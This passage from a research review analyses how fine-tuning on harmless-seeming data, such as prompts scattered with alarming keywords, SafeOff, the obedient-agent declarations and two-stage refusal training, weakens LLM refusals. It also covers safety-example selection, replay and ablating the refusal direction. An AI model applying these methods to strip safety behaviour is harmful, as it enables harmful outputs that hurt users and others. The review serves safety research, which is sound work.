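Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained not to refuse harmless questions can also lose its refusals of harmful ones, even without repeated answers. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea with supervised fine-tuning. They inserted alarming keywords into harmless prompts, kept the ordinary helpful answers, and varied the number and position of the keywords. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0.69 when four keywords were scattered through each prompt and 0.05 when the same four were placed at the end.

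### Learning to refuse less

Aligned models refuse some harmless requests because safety training teaches them to react to wording as well as meaning. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the cues a model learns this way "refusal triggers". Some triggers are harmless expressions that happened to occur in the harmful training requests, so the model later refuses harmless requests that contain them.

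Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on such a request with a helpful answer trains the model to answer where it would have refused, just as openly harmful data do. If the model learns to refuse less in general, it will also answer harmful requests more often, even if it still recognises them as harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* found this pattern in other fine-tuned models.

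But the change need not be general, because a model might learn to answer only one odd kind of harmless prompt and keep refusing everything else. Wang and colleagues propose that harmless data weaken refusals when two conditions both hold. The discrepancy must be large, meaning that the aligned model refuses many of the training prompts. The prompts must also offer no shortcut, which is a surface feature that would let the model fit the answers without becoming less inclined to refuse in general.

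### Nine versions of the training data

Wang and colleagues took ordinary instructions from a cleaned version of Alpaca and inserted one, two or four keywords at the start, at the end or in random places. For a given number of keywords, the three versions have the same keywords and answers and differ only in placement.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each version for 300 updates, then tested it on all 520 AdvBench requests, counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. To measure discrepancy, they checked how many of 300 training prompts the model refused before fine-tuning. Each table cell gives the discrepancy, then the ASR after fine-tuning. The original model's ASR was 0.01.

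| Position of the keywords | One keyword | Two keywords | Four keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 / 0.13 | 0.81 / 0.09 | 1.00 / 0.17 |
| End | 0.72 / 0.09 | 0.64 / 0.06 | 0.94 / 0.05 |
| Scattered | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.69 |

The most informative comparison is between prompts with four keywords at the end and prompts with four scattered keywords. The aligned model refused 94% of the prompts in one version and 91% in the other, a difference that could easily be chance with 300 prompts. Both versions therefore trained the model to answer about the same number of prompts that it had refused. Yet the model trained on scattered keywords later replied to about 359 of the 520 harmful requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 26 for the model trained on keywords at the end.

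The ASR after training was high only when the keywords were scattered and the aligned model had refused most of the prompts. With one scattered keyword, the aligned model refused only a third of the prompts, and the ASR was 0.11. With one keyword at the start, it refused every prompt, so the discrepancy was large, but the ASR was only 0.13.

Among the scattered versions, the ASR rises each time the discrepancy does. The rank correlation between the two across all nine versions is only 0.10, but this figure mixes the three positions, so the low value does not mean that discrepancy hardly matters.

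Moving a keyword also changes how a prompt reads, so the experiment does not hold content completely fixed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a keyword at the start makes the prompt look like a harmful request, while one in the middle of a sentence looks like noise. This would explain why a single keyword gave a discrepancy of 1.00 at the start but 0.33 when scattered. The four-keyword column is the fairest test of placement because its discrepancy is above 0.9 in all three positions.

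Each cell comes from a single training run. For comparison, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* reports that three runs with the same model and harmless dataset differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and a maximum of 26. A gap of 64 points is far outside that range, but the rise from 0.11 to 0.32 between one and two scattered keywords is not, nor are the differences among the six versions with keywords at the start or end.

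### Position as a shortcut

Suppose a training prompt is a question about keeping basil alive indoors, followed by four alarming words. The model would normally refuse, but the training answer gives advice about light and water. Training could make refusals less likely in general, or it could make the model give less weight to alarming words that follow a question. Either change would fit the training data, but the second would leave most refusals of harmful requests intact. If the words are scattered through the prompt instead, they have no fixed position that the model could learn to discount.

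Wang and colleagues also tracked the ASR during training on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With keywords at the end, the ASR rose early and then mostly fell back, as one would expect if the model first became less likely to refuse in general, then learned the narrower rule and started refusing again. With scattered keywords, the ASR also partly fell back, but was still the highest of the three after 300 updates. The model may have learned a weaker shortcut there too, such as ignoring words that don't fit the sentence. The comparison therefore depends on when training stops.

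Fine-tuned models do learn rules about position in other settings. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) studied models trained to reject malicious instructions hidden in longer texts. When these models received two harmless tasks in a row, their refusal rate on the second was often above 50% and as high as 90%, although they handled the same task correctly by itself. In the keyword experiment, the model would instead have learned to answer because of position.

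Research on inoculation prompting offers a closer parallel. This technique adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for an unwanted behaviour found in the training answers, then removes the instruction when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes that the instruction narrows the gap between what the model already does and what the answers show, reducing the pressure on the model to change in general. This reasoning is much the same as that behind the discrepancy condition.

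Riché and Warncke (2026) found an effect similar to the shortcut condition in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. A fixed instruction can tie whatever the model learns to that instruction, including behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. Rewording the instruction across the training examples could restore the wanted behaviour in ordinary use, but it also brought back more of the unwanted behaviour. A fixed cue can therefore limit how far both wanted and unwanted behaviour spread.

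Wang and colleagues infer from the low ASR that Llama used position as a shortcut in the keyword experiment, but the evidence doesn't prove it. They also have no way to tell in advance whether a dataset offers a shortcut. They considered measuring how easily the modified prompts can be told apart from the originals, but any inserted string makes this easy, wherever it is placed. Without an independent measure, the explanation could become circular, because someone could always blame a failed transfer on an unnoticed shortcut.

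A direct test would be to give the model trained with keywords at the end new harmless prompts with the keywords elsewhere. If it had learned to discount the final words, it should answer when the keywords come last but still refuse many prompts with the keywords in the middle. Researchers could also add the keywords to the end of harmful test requests. The model would still refuse if it ignores the keywords, but would comply if it treats them as a signal to answer. An ASR of 0.05 on requests without the keywords can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

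The gap also has a simpler possible explanation. Harmful requests usually have their alarming words inside the sentence, so prompts with scattered keywords may resemble the test requests more than prompts with a block of keywords at the end do. The model might then have learned only to answer sentences that contain alarming words, rather than to refuse less in general. Testing it on harmful requests without obviously alarming words would help distinguish these possibilities.

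Finally, refusals may differ in strength even when the number of refused prompts is matched. A model may refuse one prompt with a probability of 0.6 and another with a probability of 0.99. Both count as refusals, but the second takes a larger change to overcome. Wang and colleagues measured refusal strength in a different experiment, but they do not report it for the keyword versions.

### What the account implies for the obedient-agent dataset

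The same reasoning suggests another explanation for the effect of the five declarations in the obedient-agent dataset. An aligned model would probably not promise total obedience if someone asked whether it would ever refuse an instruction. Training on the declarations therefore changes the model a lot, even though they contain nothing dangerous, while training on an explanation of gravity or a joke about cats hardly changes it. This could explain why the attack worked much less well when Xie and colleagues replaced the declarations with five additional harmless tasks. It does not explain why shuffling the examples or rewording the declarations also weakened the attack.

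Wang and colleagues also tested this kind of data and got very different results from Qi and colleagues. Their version must have had more than the original ten examples, since they report that a safety classifier flagged 5% of it and that the aligned Llama-3.1-8B refused 8% of the prompts. After fine-tuning, that model's mean score on AdvBench was 1.00, the lowest possible on a scale from 1 to 5, so it gave no harmful answers.

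A discrepancy of 8% leaves the model with few refusals to unlearn. The dataset also has a fixed role-play system prompt, which could act as a shortcut. Qi and colleagues kept this prompt in their tests. If Wang and colleagues left it out, both results could be right. This is only one possible explanation, because the models and data also differ.

### Stronger refusals and larger doses

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a larger discrepancy does more damage when there is no obvious shortcut. They built a larger dataset, SafeOff, from harmless requests and their ordinary answers. Fine-tuning three small models on it raised the mean AdvBench score to between 2.08 and 2.82, compared with 1.00 to 1.13 for unmodified data and 4.59 to 4.74 for openly harmful data.

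The researchers chose 100 harmless instructions and four wordings of each, which the aligned model was increasingly inclined to refuse. Each wording went into a separate dataset, and the answers were the same in all four. They measured the inclination to refuse by the aligned model's loss on the fixed sentence "I can't fulfill that request." A lower loss means the model is more likely to write that sentence. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset for 250 updates.

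| Refusal loss per token | Prompts refused before fine-tuning | Mean AdvBench score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 6% | 1.07 |
| 0.89 | 18% | 1.62 |
| 0.58 | 49% | 1.72 |
| 0.26 | 88% | 2.03 |

A loss of 1.19 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.30 for each token of the refusal, and a loss of 0.26 to about 0.77. The more likely the model was to refuse the prompts, the more harmful its later answers became. Fine-tuning on the original wording of the same instructions gave a score of 1.00.

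If refusal strength had no effect, the four scores would still fall in this order by chance about once in 24 attempts. The score rose unevenly, by 0.55 when the share of refused prompts went from 6% to 18%, but by only 0.10 when it went from 18% to 49%. With a single run for each dataset, we can't tell whether the unevenness is noise or whether the versions differ in some other important way. For example, a heavily reworded question may no longer fit its original answer well.

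Ordinary rewording accounts for little of the effect. On Llama-3.2-3B, simple paraphrases of the instructions led to an ASR of 0.16 after 1,000 updates, compared with 0.04 for the original instructions and 0.94 for SafeOff.

Another experiment on the same model varied the dose. Every dataset had 1,000 examples, some from SafeOff and the rest from ordinary data.

| Share from SafeOff | ASR | Mean AdvBench score |
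|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.33 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 1.48 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 2.27 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 2.47 |

Most of the damage appeared only when SafeOff made up more than 70% of the data. But adding ordinary examples did not reliably prevent it in the dilution experiment, where Wang and colleagues kept all 1,000 SafeOff examples and added between 500 and 2,000 dialogue summaries or school mathematics problems. The ASR stayed at 0.79 or higher in seven of the eight mixtures and fell to 0.56 in the other, which had 2,000 mathematics problems.

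When half the data came from SafeOff, the ASR was 0.15 in the dose experiment but 0.86 with dialogue summaries and 0.81 with mathematics problems. The dose experiment used 500 SafeOff examples instead of 1,000, so the number of different examples may matter more than their share. The type of ordinary data may matter too, because general instructions resemble the SafeOff prompts more closely than summaries or mathematics problems do. The experiments differ in both the number of SafeOff examples and the type of ordinary data, so their effects can't be separated.

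The dilution results also suggest how noisy these numbers are. Adding 500 dialogue summaries lowered the ASR from 0.94 to 0.79, but with 2,000 it was 0.96. It is hard to see why more dilution would do more damage, so differences of 10 or 20 points between single runs probably mean little.

The mixture with an ASR of 0.96 had a mean judge score of only 1.90. Almost none of its replies contained a refusal phrase, but the judge rated most of them barely harmful or harmless. The keyword grid uses the same phrase matching and has no judge scores. Its ASR of 0.69 is good evidence that the model stopped giving stock refusals, but the share of useful harmful answers could be much lower. Having the judge score the replies from the two versions with four keywords would show how much of the gap remains.

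Training on harmless prompts that sound dangerous doesn't always weaken safety. *FalseReject* (2025) describes a dataset of such prompts with answers that reason explicitly about the context. Fine-tuning on it reduced unnecessary refusals, and reasoning models trained on a mixture that included it were much safer than those trained only on general reasoning data. The comparison is with models that already did badly on safety tests, so it doesn't show that an aligned model would keep all its refusals. It does suggest that the type of answer affects safety. An answer that explains why a request is harmless may teach the model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, whereas a plain answer only trains it not to refuse.

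Wang and colleagues tried to test the role of the answers by replacing them with refusals. They consider the test inconclusive because the resulting models refused most or all harmless requests as well.

All these experiments used LoRA on models with three to eight billion weights. The smallest dataset had 100 examples, so the experiments can't directly show why ten are sometimes enough. A smaller dataset should allow more shortcuts, because more rules fit ten prompts than fit a thousand. Yet models often generalise broadly from ten openly harmful examples, and the account doesn't explain why they learn the broad rule instead of a narrow one.

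### The two-stage method reconsidered

Wang and colleagues' account can also explain the two-stage method of Xie and colleagues, although neither group has tested this explanation. After the refusal stage, the model refuses every harmless question, so the discrepancy at the start of the answer stage is close to 1.00. The ten questions cover subjects such as building a birdhouse and organising a park clean-up, and they contain no inserted cue that the model could learn to ignore. Both conditions for transfer therefore seem to hold. The answer stage then trains the model to answer where it would have refused, as training with scattered keywords does.

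The weak result without a refusal stage fits as well, because an aligned model already answers such questions, which leaves almost no discrepancy.

Xie and colleagues' overfitting explanation gives the repeated answer a special role, whereas in Wang and colleagues' account, repetition matters only because it is an efficient way to make the model refuse everything.

Another result from Xie and colleagues fits both explanations. When the two stages used different questions, the answer stage needed about ten more epochs but ended up equally effective. A model that refuses everything has a refusal to unlearn whichever question is used, and an overfitted model should be sensitive to any new answers.

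Xie and colleagues' experiment lacked two controls that would decide between the explanations. One would use varied refusals, and the other would repeat a statement that isn't a refusal. If Wang and colleagues are right, only the varied refusals should lead to a loss of safety after the answer stage.

Before the answer stage, the researchers would need to check that the model with varied refusals refuses nearly all harmless questions. Otherwise, a weak result could be due to a smaller discrepancy.

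Building on the keyword experiment, researchers could also change only the answer stage by ending all ten questions with the same harmless phrase. The first stage would keep its repeated refusal. The model could then learn to answer only when it sees that phrase, in which case it should still refuse harmful requests that lack it. The overfitting explanation gives no obvious reason why the phrase would make a difference.

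## Which ordinary datasets weaken refusal, and when added safety examples preserve it

Most people fine-tune chat models on ordinary tasks such as summarising documents, answering exam questions or writing code, rather than on prompts scattered with alarming keywords or a single repeated refusal. It would help them to know beforehand whether their data will weaken the model's refusals. Researchers have tried to predict this from the data's format, style and similarity to harmful examples.

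### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, ranked harmless examples by how closely they resembled a small set of openly harmful ones. One measure of resemblance compared representations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. The other compared gradients, so an example ranked highly if training on it would change the model's weights in much the same direction as training on a harmful answer. After fine-tuning on 100 top-ranked examples, Llama-2-7b-Chat answered more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

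Many of the top-ranked examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions. Harmful answers are often step-by-step instructions, so ranking examples by their resemblance to harmful answers may just reflect layout. The experiment shows that some harmless examples weaken refusal far more than others. But the selected examples differed from the random ones in subject, length and format, so the experiment can't isolate which of these was responsible.

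Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that harmless examples chosen without comparing them to harmful data can do even more damage than those chosen for their similarity to it. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters of similar examples and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of questions that ask for lists. They report that this caused 15.7% more harm than fine-tuning on the 100 examples most similar to harmful data, and 16.3% more in the same comparison on Dolly.

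Hsiung and colleagues attribute the weakened refusal to similarity among the examples, much as Xie and colleagues do for the obedient-agent dataset. But the examples in Hsiung and colleagues' set were also full of lists. Separating the effects of similarity and list format would require testing equally uniform clusters in other formats.

### Correlations across whole datasets

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) compared whole datasets rather than ranking single examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, on engineering, legal and cybersecurity questions, and on two openly harmful datasets. They then attacked each model with three automated methods that search for wording to get past its refusals. Their attack success rate (ASR) therefore measures resistance to deliberate attack, and it was already 18.8% before fine-tuning.

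The four ordinary datasets raised the attack success rate to between 20.0% and 21.7%, and the harmful ones raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%. These rates are all consistent with a test of 80 requests per attack. If that was the test size, the ordinary dataset with the largest effect added only seven successes in 240 attempts.

Pandey and colleagues report that the attack success rate (ASR) was higher for datasets with longer answers, more toxic prompts and less varied vocabulary in the answers (rank correlations of 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71). Their p-values, all below 0.002, are consistent with a calculation using 18 data points, but there were only six datasets. With six points, a correlation of this size has a p-value above 0.1.

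The two harmful datasets also largely determine the result. The more damaging one had answers averaging 374 tokens, compared with 56 in Alpaca, so the effects of length and harmfulness can't be separated. The vocabulary measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words, so it falls automatically as answers get longer.

The paper also uses a causal analysis to estimate how much of each feature's effect passes through changes in the model's representations. The analysis assumes in advance which features cause which changes. No experiment varied the length or toxicity of the data while keeping the rest fixed, so these results are still correlations, and they reveal little about differences between ordinary datasets.

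### The same prompts in different styles

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the style of answers by having Llama-2-7b-Chat rewrite the answers to 1,000 harmless Alpaca prompts as either poems or numbered points. GPT-4 then filtered out harmful or poor examples. For comparison, they also used 1,000 random, unmodified Alpaca examples. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge.

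| Training answers | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Original Alpaca answers | 20.2% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Poems | 14.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Numbered points | 80.4% | 75.2% | 72.7% |

This is much better evidence than a correlation because the poems and the numbered points came from the same process and differ mainly in style. The poems weakened refusals only slightly, even though a poem is at least as distinctive as a list, so a strong, uniform style is not enough to undo refusals.

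The rewriting also changed some content. In one printed example, the answer to a question about the capital of France gives Paris as its first point, then adds that the capital "is actually a city".

Zhao and colleagues think the model learns a dominant feature at the expense of its safety training, but this does not explain why numbered points dominate and verse does not. The reason may be how the answers begin. The numbered answers they print start with "1.", while a poem can start with almost any word. A model could fit the numbered data by learning to start every reply with "1.", which would displace "I can't" just as "Of course" would. Researchers could test this by putting a different introductory sentence before each list.

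Two other styles weakened refusal as much or more. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on answers with repeated phrases gave an ASR of 73.5%, and answers laid out like a BASIC program gave 99.2%. However, the researchers produced these answers using text strings they had optimised on harmful data. Even after filtering, the answers may have carried over more than style from those strings, so the poems and numbered points are a cleaner comparison.

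### Short answers and large gradients

Examples that aren't lists can also weaken refusal. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ranked about 15,000 Dolly examples by gradient size, ignoring direction. They fine-tuned two models on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with gradients near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random, using the same training settings each time. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench.

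| Training examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Gradients near the median | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Random | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| Largest gradients | 15.1% | 18.4% |

Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 of the examples and found that those with the largest gradients had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens. Many were classification tasks or questions about a given passage. Answers averaged 54.6 tokens in examples with middling gradients and 201.7 in those with the smallest. A chat model usually replies in full sentences, so it gives a one-word answer a low probability.

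This is a discrepancy as Wang and colleagues use the term, even though the model would not have refused the question. It also fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that a model became much less harmful when trained on its own answers.

Length may account for part of the ranking. An average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, so short answers would tend to have larger gradients even if the model assigned every token the same probability. Here the short answers were also harder to predict, with a loss of 5.23 per token compared with 1.67 for the long ones. Separating the effects of length and predictability would require short answers with a low loss per token.

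To test whether large gradients do damage simply by moving the weights further, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks in a row and capped the size of each gradient. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 31.2%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training. Choosing examples with moderate gradients lowered it to 10.2%. A random selection gave 31.1%, so using less data does not explain the drop to 10.2%.

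Selecting examples in this way reduced task performance only slightly but took 51% more computing. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer, at 8.4%, and lowered the average task score by 0.8 points.

### Safety examples in the format of the task

Adding refusals to the training data is a common defence, and it can also test explanations of why fine-tuning weakens refusal. Qi and colleagues found that mixing ten safety examples into the obedient-agent dataset removed most of its effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The declarations of obedience and the eager openings were still in the data, so neither is enough to undo refusals when other examples show the model refusing. Ten safety examples did much less to preserve refusals when the dataset contained 100 openly harmful examples.

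The format of the safety examples may matter as well. In *Mimicking User Data*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on seven datasets for well-defined tasks, such as true-or-false questions, school mathematics and sentence completion. They found that people who used the usual task format were unlikely to end up with a harmful model by accident. Restructuring the same questions and answers as instructions with full replies, or putting them in an obedient-agent template, could make the models considerably more harmful.

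Changing a question into an instruction is a fairly controlled test of format because it keeps most of the content. The obedience template also adds statements about obeying, so it is a less controlled test. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* also found a difference between instruction-style and task-style data in its 138 fine-tuned models.

Eiras and colleagues then compared adding safety examples in their original form, adding only the 100 longest, and adding versions that another language model had rewritten in the format and style of the task. The rewritten examples preserved refusals best, with similar task performance.

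Wang and colleagues' shortcut account could explain why the format of the added safety examples matters. If all the task examples have one format and all the refusals have another, the model can learn to answer in the task format and refuse in ordinary conversation. It would then answer a harmful request written in the task format. When both kinds of example share a format, the model has to use the meaning of the request to decide whether to refuse.

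Hsiung and colleagues' work seems to support the opposite advice. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on general chat data and 5,000 safety examples, chosen to be either most or least similar to a later task. Before that task, all versions had a harmfulness score (the share of unsafe replies) of about 7%. The table gives the scores after it.

| Later training data | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
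|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% |
| Dialogue summaries | 39.00% | 36.67% | 35.67% |
| 100 list examples | 74.33% | 72.67% | 71.67% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 67.00% | 66.67% | 69.67% |

Similarity to earlier safety data is at best a weak predictor of how well refusals survive later training. Less similar safety data gave slightly stronger refusals in three of the four cases, but the gaps are only three to five points, and each score has a sampling error of nearly three points with about 300 test requests. On the 13-billion-weight model, the gap reached 10.33 points for dialogue summaries. However, the version with less similar safety data was already safer before that task, at 10.33% compared with 16.67%, so the later training can't have caused the whole gap.

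Both recommendations can be right because they concern safety examples added at different times. If the model trains on the safety examples first, a later task that resembles them may overwrite what it learned. But when they are mixed into task data they resemble, the model can't use format to decide when to refuse.

A fixed cue can also protect refusals. Hsiung and colleagues tested a defence that adds a secret phrase to harmful training requests and pairs them with refusals. The company running the model then adds the phrase to every request. On a Llama-2-7B model trained first on all 7,700 safety examples and then on Alpaca, the defence lowered the harmfulness score from 32.33% to 3.67%, while ordinary safety examples lowered it to 21.67%. The defence relies on the model associating the phrase with refusal, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the phrase out.

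### Choosing the safety examples

Adding safety examples can make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The safety examples came from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-3-8B across the seven tasks.

| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
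|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 20.24% |
| Random | 59.23% | 7.50% |
| Longest answers | 50.19% | 53.74% |
| Rewritten in the task's format | 20.46% | 6.07% |
| Refusals only, balanced across kinds of harm | 27.89% | 6.04% |
| Chosen by DataRx | 13.70% | 4.31% |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the attack success rate against Llama, at least partly because some of the dataset's supposedly safe answers are not refusals. One responds to a question about slipping an insect into someone's food with advice on getting the person to eat it. At a ratio of one safety example to 100 task examples, a dataset with 7,000 to 10,000 task examples gains only 70 to 100 safety examples, but a few dozen compliant answers to harmful requests can undo refusals.

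Long answers are probably less likely to be plain refusals, which would explain why adding even Aegis examples did harm when the longest answers were chosen. Using only the refusals from BeaverTails removed most of the damage, but Llama still did worse than with no safety examples, so the BeaverTails data must have other problems.

DataRx uses the model's internal representations to choose requests for which the model's own reply is much less of a refusal than the reply in the safety dataset. The idea is that the model learns little from a refusal if it would have refused anyway.

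Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea more directly by dividing harmful requests from Aegis into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely, then pairing every request with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, fine-tuning on the requests the model had answered produced a lower ASR than fine-tuning on those it had refused. Since the refusals were identical, the difference must come from the requests. The discrepancy argument therefore applies to repair as well as damage, because both depend on how far the training answer is from the model's usual reply.

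The exact benefit of DataRx is less certain. It selects only from refusals, so its advantage over random examples includes the benefit of leaving out bad answers. A later table in the paper also lists different results for DataRx, 17.19% instead of 13.70% with BeaverTails and 5.48% instead of 4.31% with Aegis. On Aegis, a balanced selection of refusals did almost as well as DataRx.

The results also independently test the rewriting method of Eiras and colleagues. Aegis is the better dataset for this test, because a rewriting model might also clean up the bad answers in BeaverTails. Using rewritten instead of random Aegis examples lowered the average ASR from 7.50% to 6.07% for Llama, from 13.77% to 9.59% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 37.77% to 30.14% for Mistral-7B. A matching format therefore seems to help modestly.

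It barely changed Llama's attack success rate after training on code (21.75% against 21.49%) or translation (12.03% against 11.56%). Even with DataRx, the rate was 15.00% after code training. One safety example per 100 may be too few for these tasks, or the difficulty may have little to do with format.

Zhang and colleagues also dispute the reassuring conclusion about ordinary task data. Most of their tasks weakened refusals much more at a learning rate ten times higher. The higher rate also generally improved task accuracy, so a well-meaning developer might choose it. Mistral, which had the weakest refusals to begin with, lost many of them even at the lower rate. How much a dataset weakens refusals therefore also depends on the model and the training settings.

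Adding safety examples usually changed task accuracy by no more than about two points. But as the attack success rate fell, the models generally refused more of the harmless requests in XSTest, which only sound dangerous.

### The order of whole tasks

Developers often train one model on several tasks in turn. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the order of the tasks matters. They fine-tuned two models on code completion, German news summaries and science questions in all six orders, with 5,000 examples per task. They used LoRA and merged each task's correction into the model before starting the next. The table gives the ASR on 240 harmful HarmBench requests after the third task.

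| Order of training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |

All six versions of a model had trained on the same 15,000 examples in different orders, yet the results for Llama ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. Three random seeds for one of the orders gave a standard deviation of only 2.5 points. This is much stronger evidence that order matters than the single shuffled result for the obedient-agent dataset. But it comes from reordering blocks of thousands of examples, so it doesn't show that the order of ten examples has a similar effect.

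The last task had the most influence. For Llama, the final ASR averaged 47.7% with science last, about 31% with summaries last and 22% with code last. Science questions did less harm when they came first, raising Llama's ASR only from 5.8% to 10.4%.

Ordinary training could also lower the ASR. In one training order, a final round of code training lowered Mistral's ASR from 72.9% to 57.9%. The ASR alone can't show whether the model started refusing again or became worse at writing the kind of answer that counts as harmful.

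Refusal weakened even when all the training tasks were of one kind. Training on three successive batches of code, 5,000 examples in total, raised the attack success rate by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

### Replay and false refusals

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried to prevent the damage with replay, which mixes a fixed set of earlier or additional examples into every task. Their set had 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers.

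They used these 500 examples in two ways. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trained the model on the stored answers, while distillation trained it to match the original model's score for each possible next token. The table shows averages over three of the task orders. False refusals are the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model declined.

| Use of the 500 examples | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: false refusals | Llama: ASR | Llama: false refusals |
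|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

The stored answers almost eliminated harmful replies but made both models refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Distillation mostly preserved each model's original behaviour, which was good for Llama but left Mistral answering nearly half of the harmful requests. The replay methods used the same 500 examples in the same proportion, so the large differences in their results come from the training target rather than the arrangement of the data.

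On OR-Bench, a harder set of harmless requests, training on the stored answers raised Mistral's false refusals from 13.0% to 66.4%. Llama originally refused 72.4% of these requests, and training on the tasks alone lowered that to 11.1%. Llama therefore became less likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, as one would expect if fine-tuning made it less inclined to refuse in general.

Safety examples can also work when the model already refuses the requests in them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado included only harmful requests that the original model refused, and training on the stored answers still cut Mistral's ASR to 1.0%. But they used about one safety example for every ten task examples, far more than Zhang and colleagues did. Choosing requests that the model fails to refuse may matter most when only a few safety examples can be added.

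With both kinds of replay, the order of the tasks hardly affected the final ASR, which ranged from 0.8% to 2.1% for Llama and from 6.2% to 8.8% for Mistral across all six orders. Scores on the three tasks stayed close to those without replay, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the increase in false refusals.

In two of the orders, the researchers changed Mistral's mixture of safety examples to equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, keeping the total at 500. This reduced false refusals on OR-Bench by 11 to 15 points, while the ASR rose by one to six points.

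## What changes inside the model

After fine-tuning, a model may answer a harmful request because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still does but refuses less. Refusal rates can't show which explanation is correct, so researchers have to examine the activations the model computes before it writes anything. The answer affects the repair, because the model has to relearn the distinction if it has lost it, but otherwise only needs to start acting on it. Wang and colleagues' account of discrepancy and shortcuts fits the second explanation better, as does the idea of spurious forgetting.

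### The refusal direction

For every token it reads, a chat model keeps a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. This running list is the residual stream, and its value at one token and layer is a state. It starts as a fixed code for the token, and each layer adds to it. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the state of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, then

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{attention}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(l)}$$

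Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a probability for every possible next token.

Chat software wraps each request in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The model has processed the whole request by the request's last token, but it computes the first token of its answer slightly later, at the last token of the template.

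Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusals in the template tokens that follow the request. They took the average state over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer and at each of those template tokens, then kept the $r$ that best controlled refusals on a separate set of instructions, which they called the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the component along $r$ from every state largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding $r$ made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

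Refusal probably involves more than one direction in a model's activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 11 kinds of refusal, each with its own direction, including refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. But steering a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making it refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often.

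### Telling harmfulness and refusal apart

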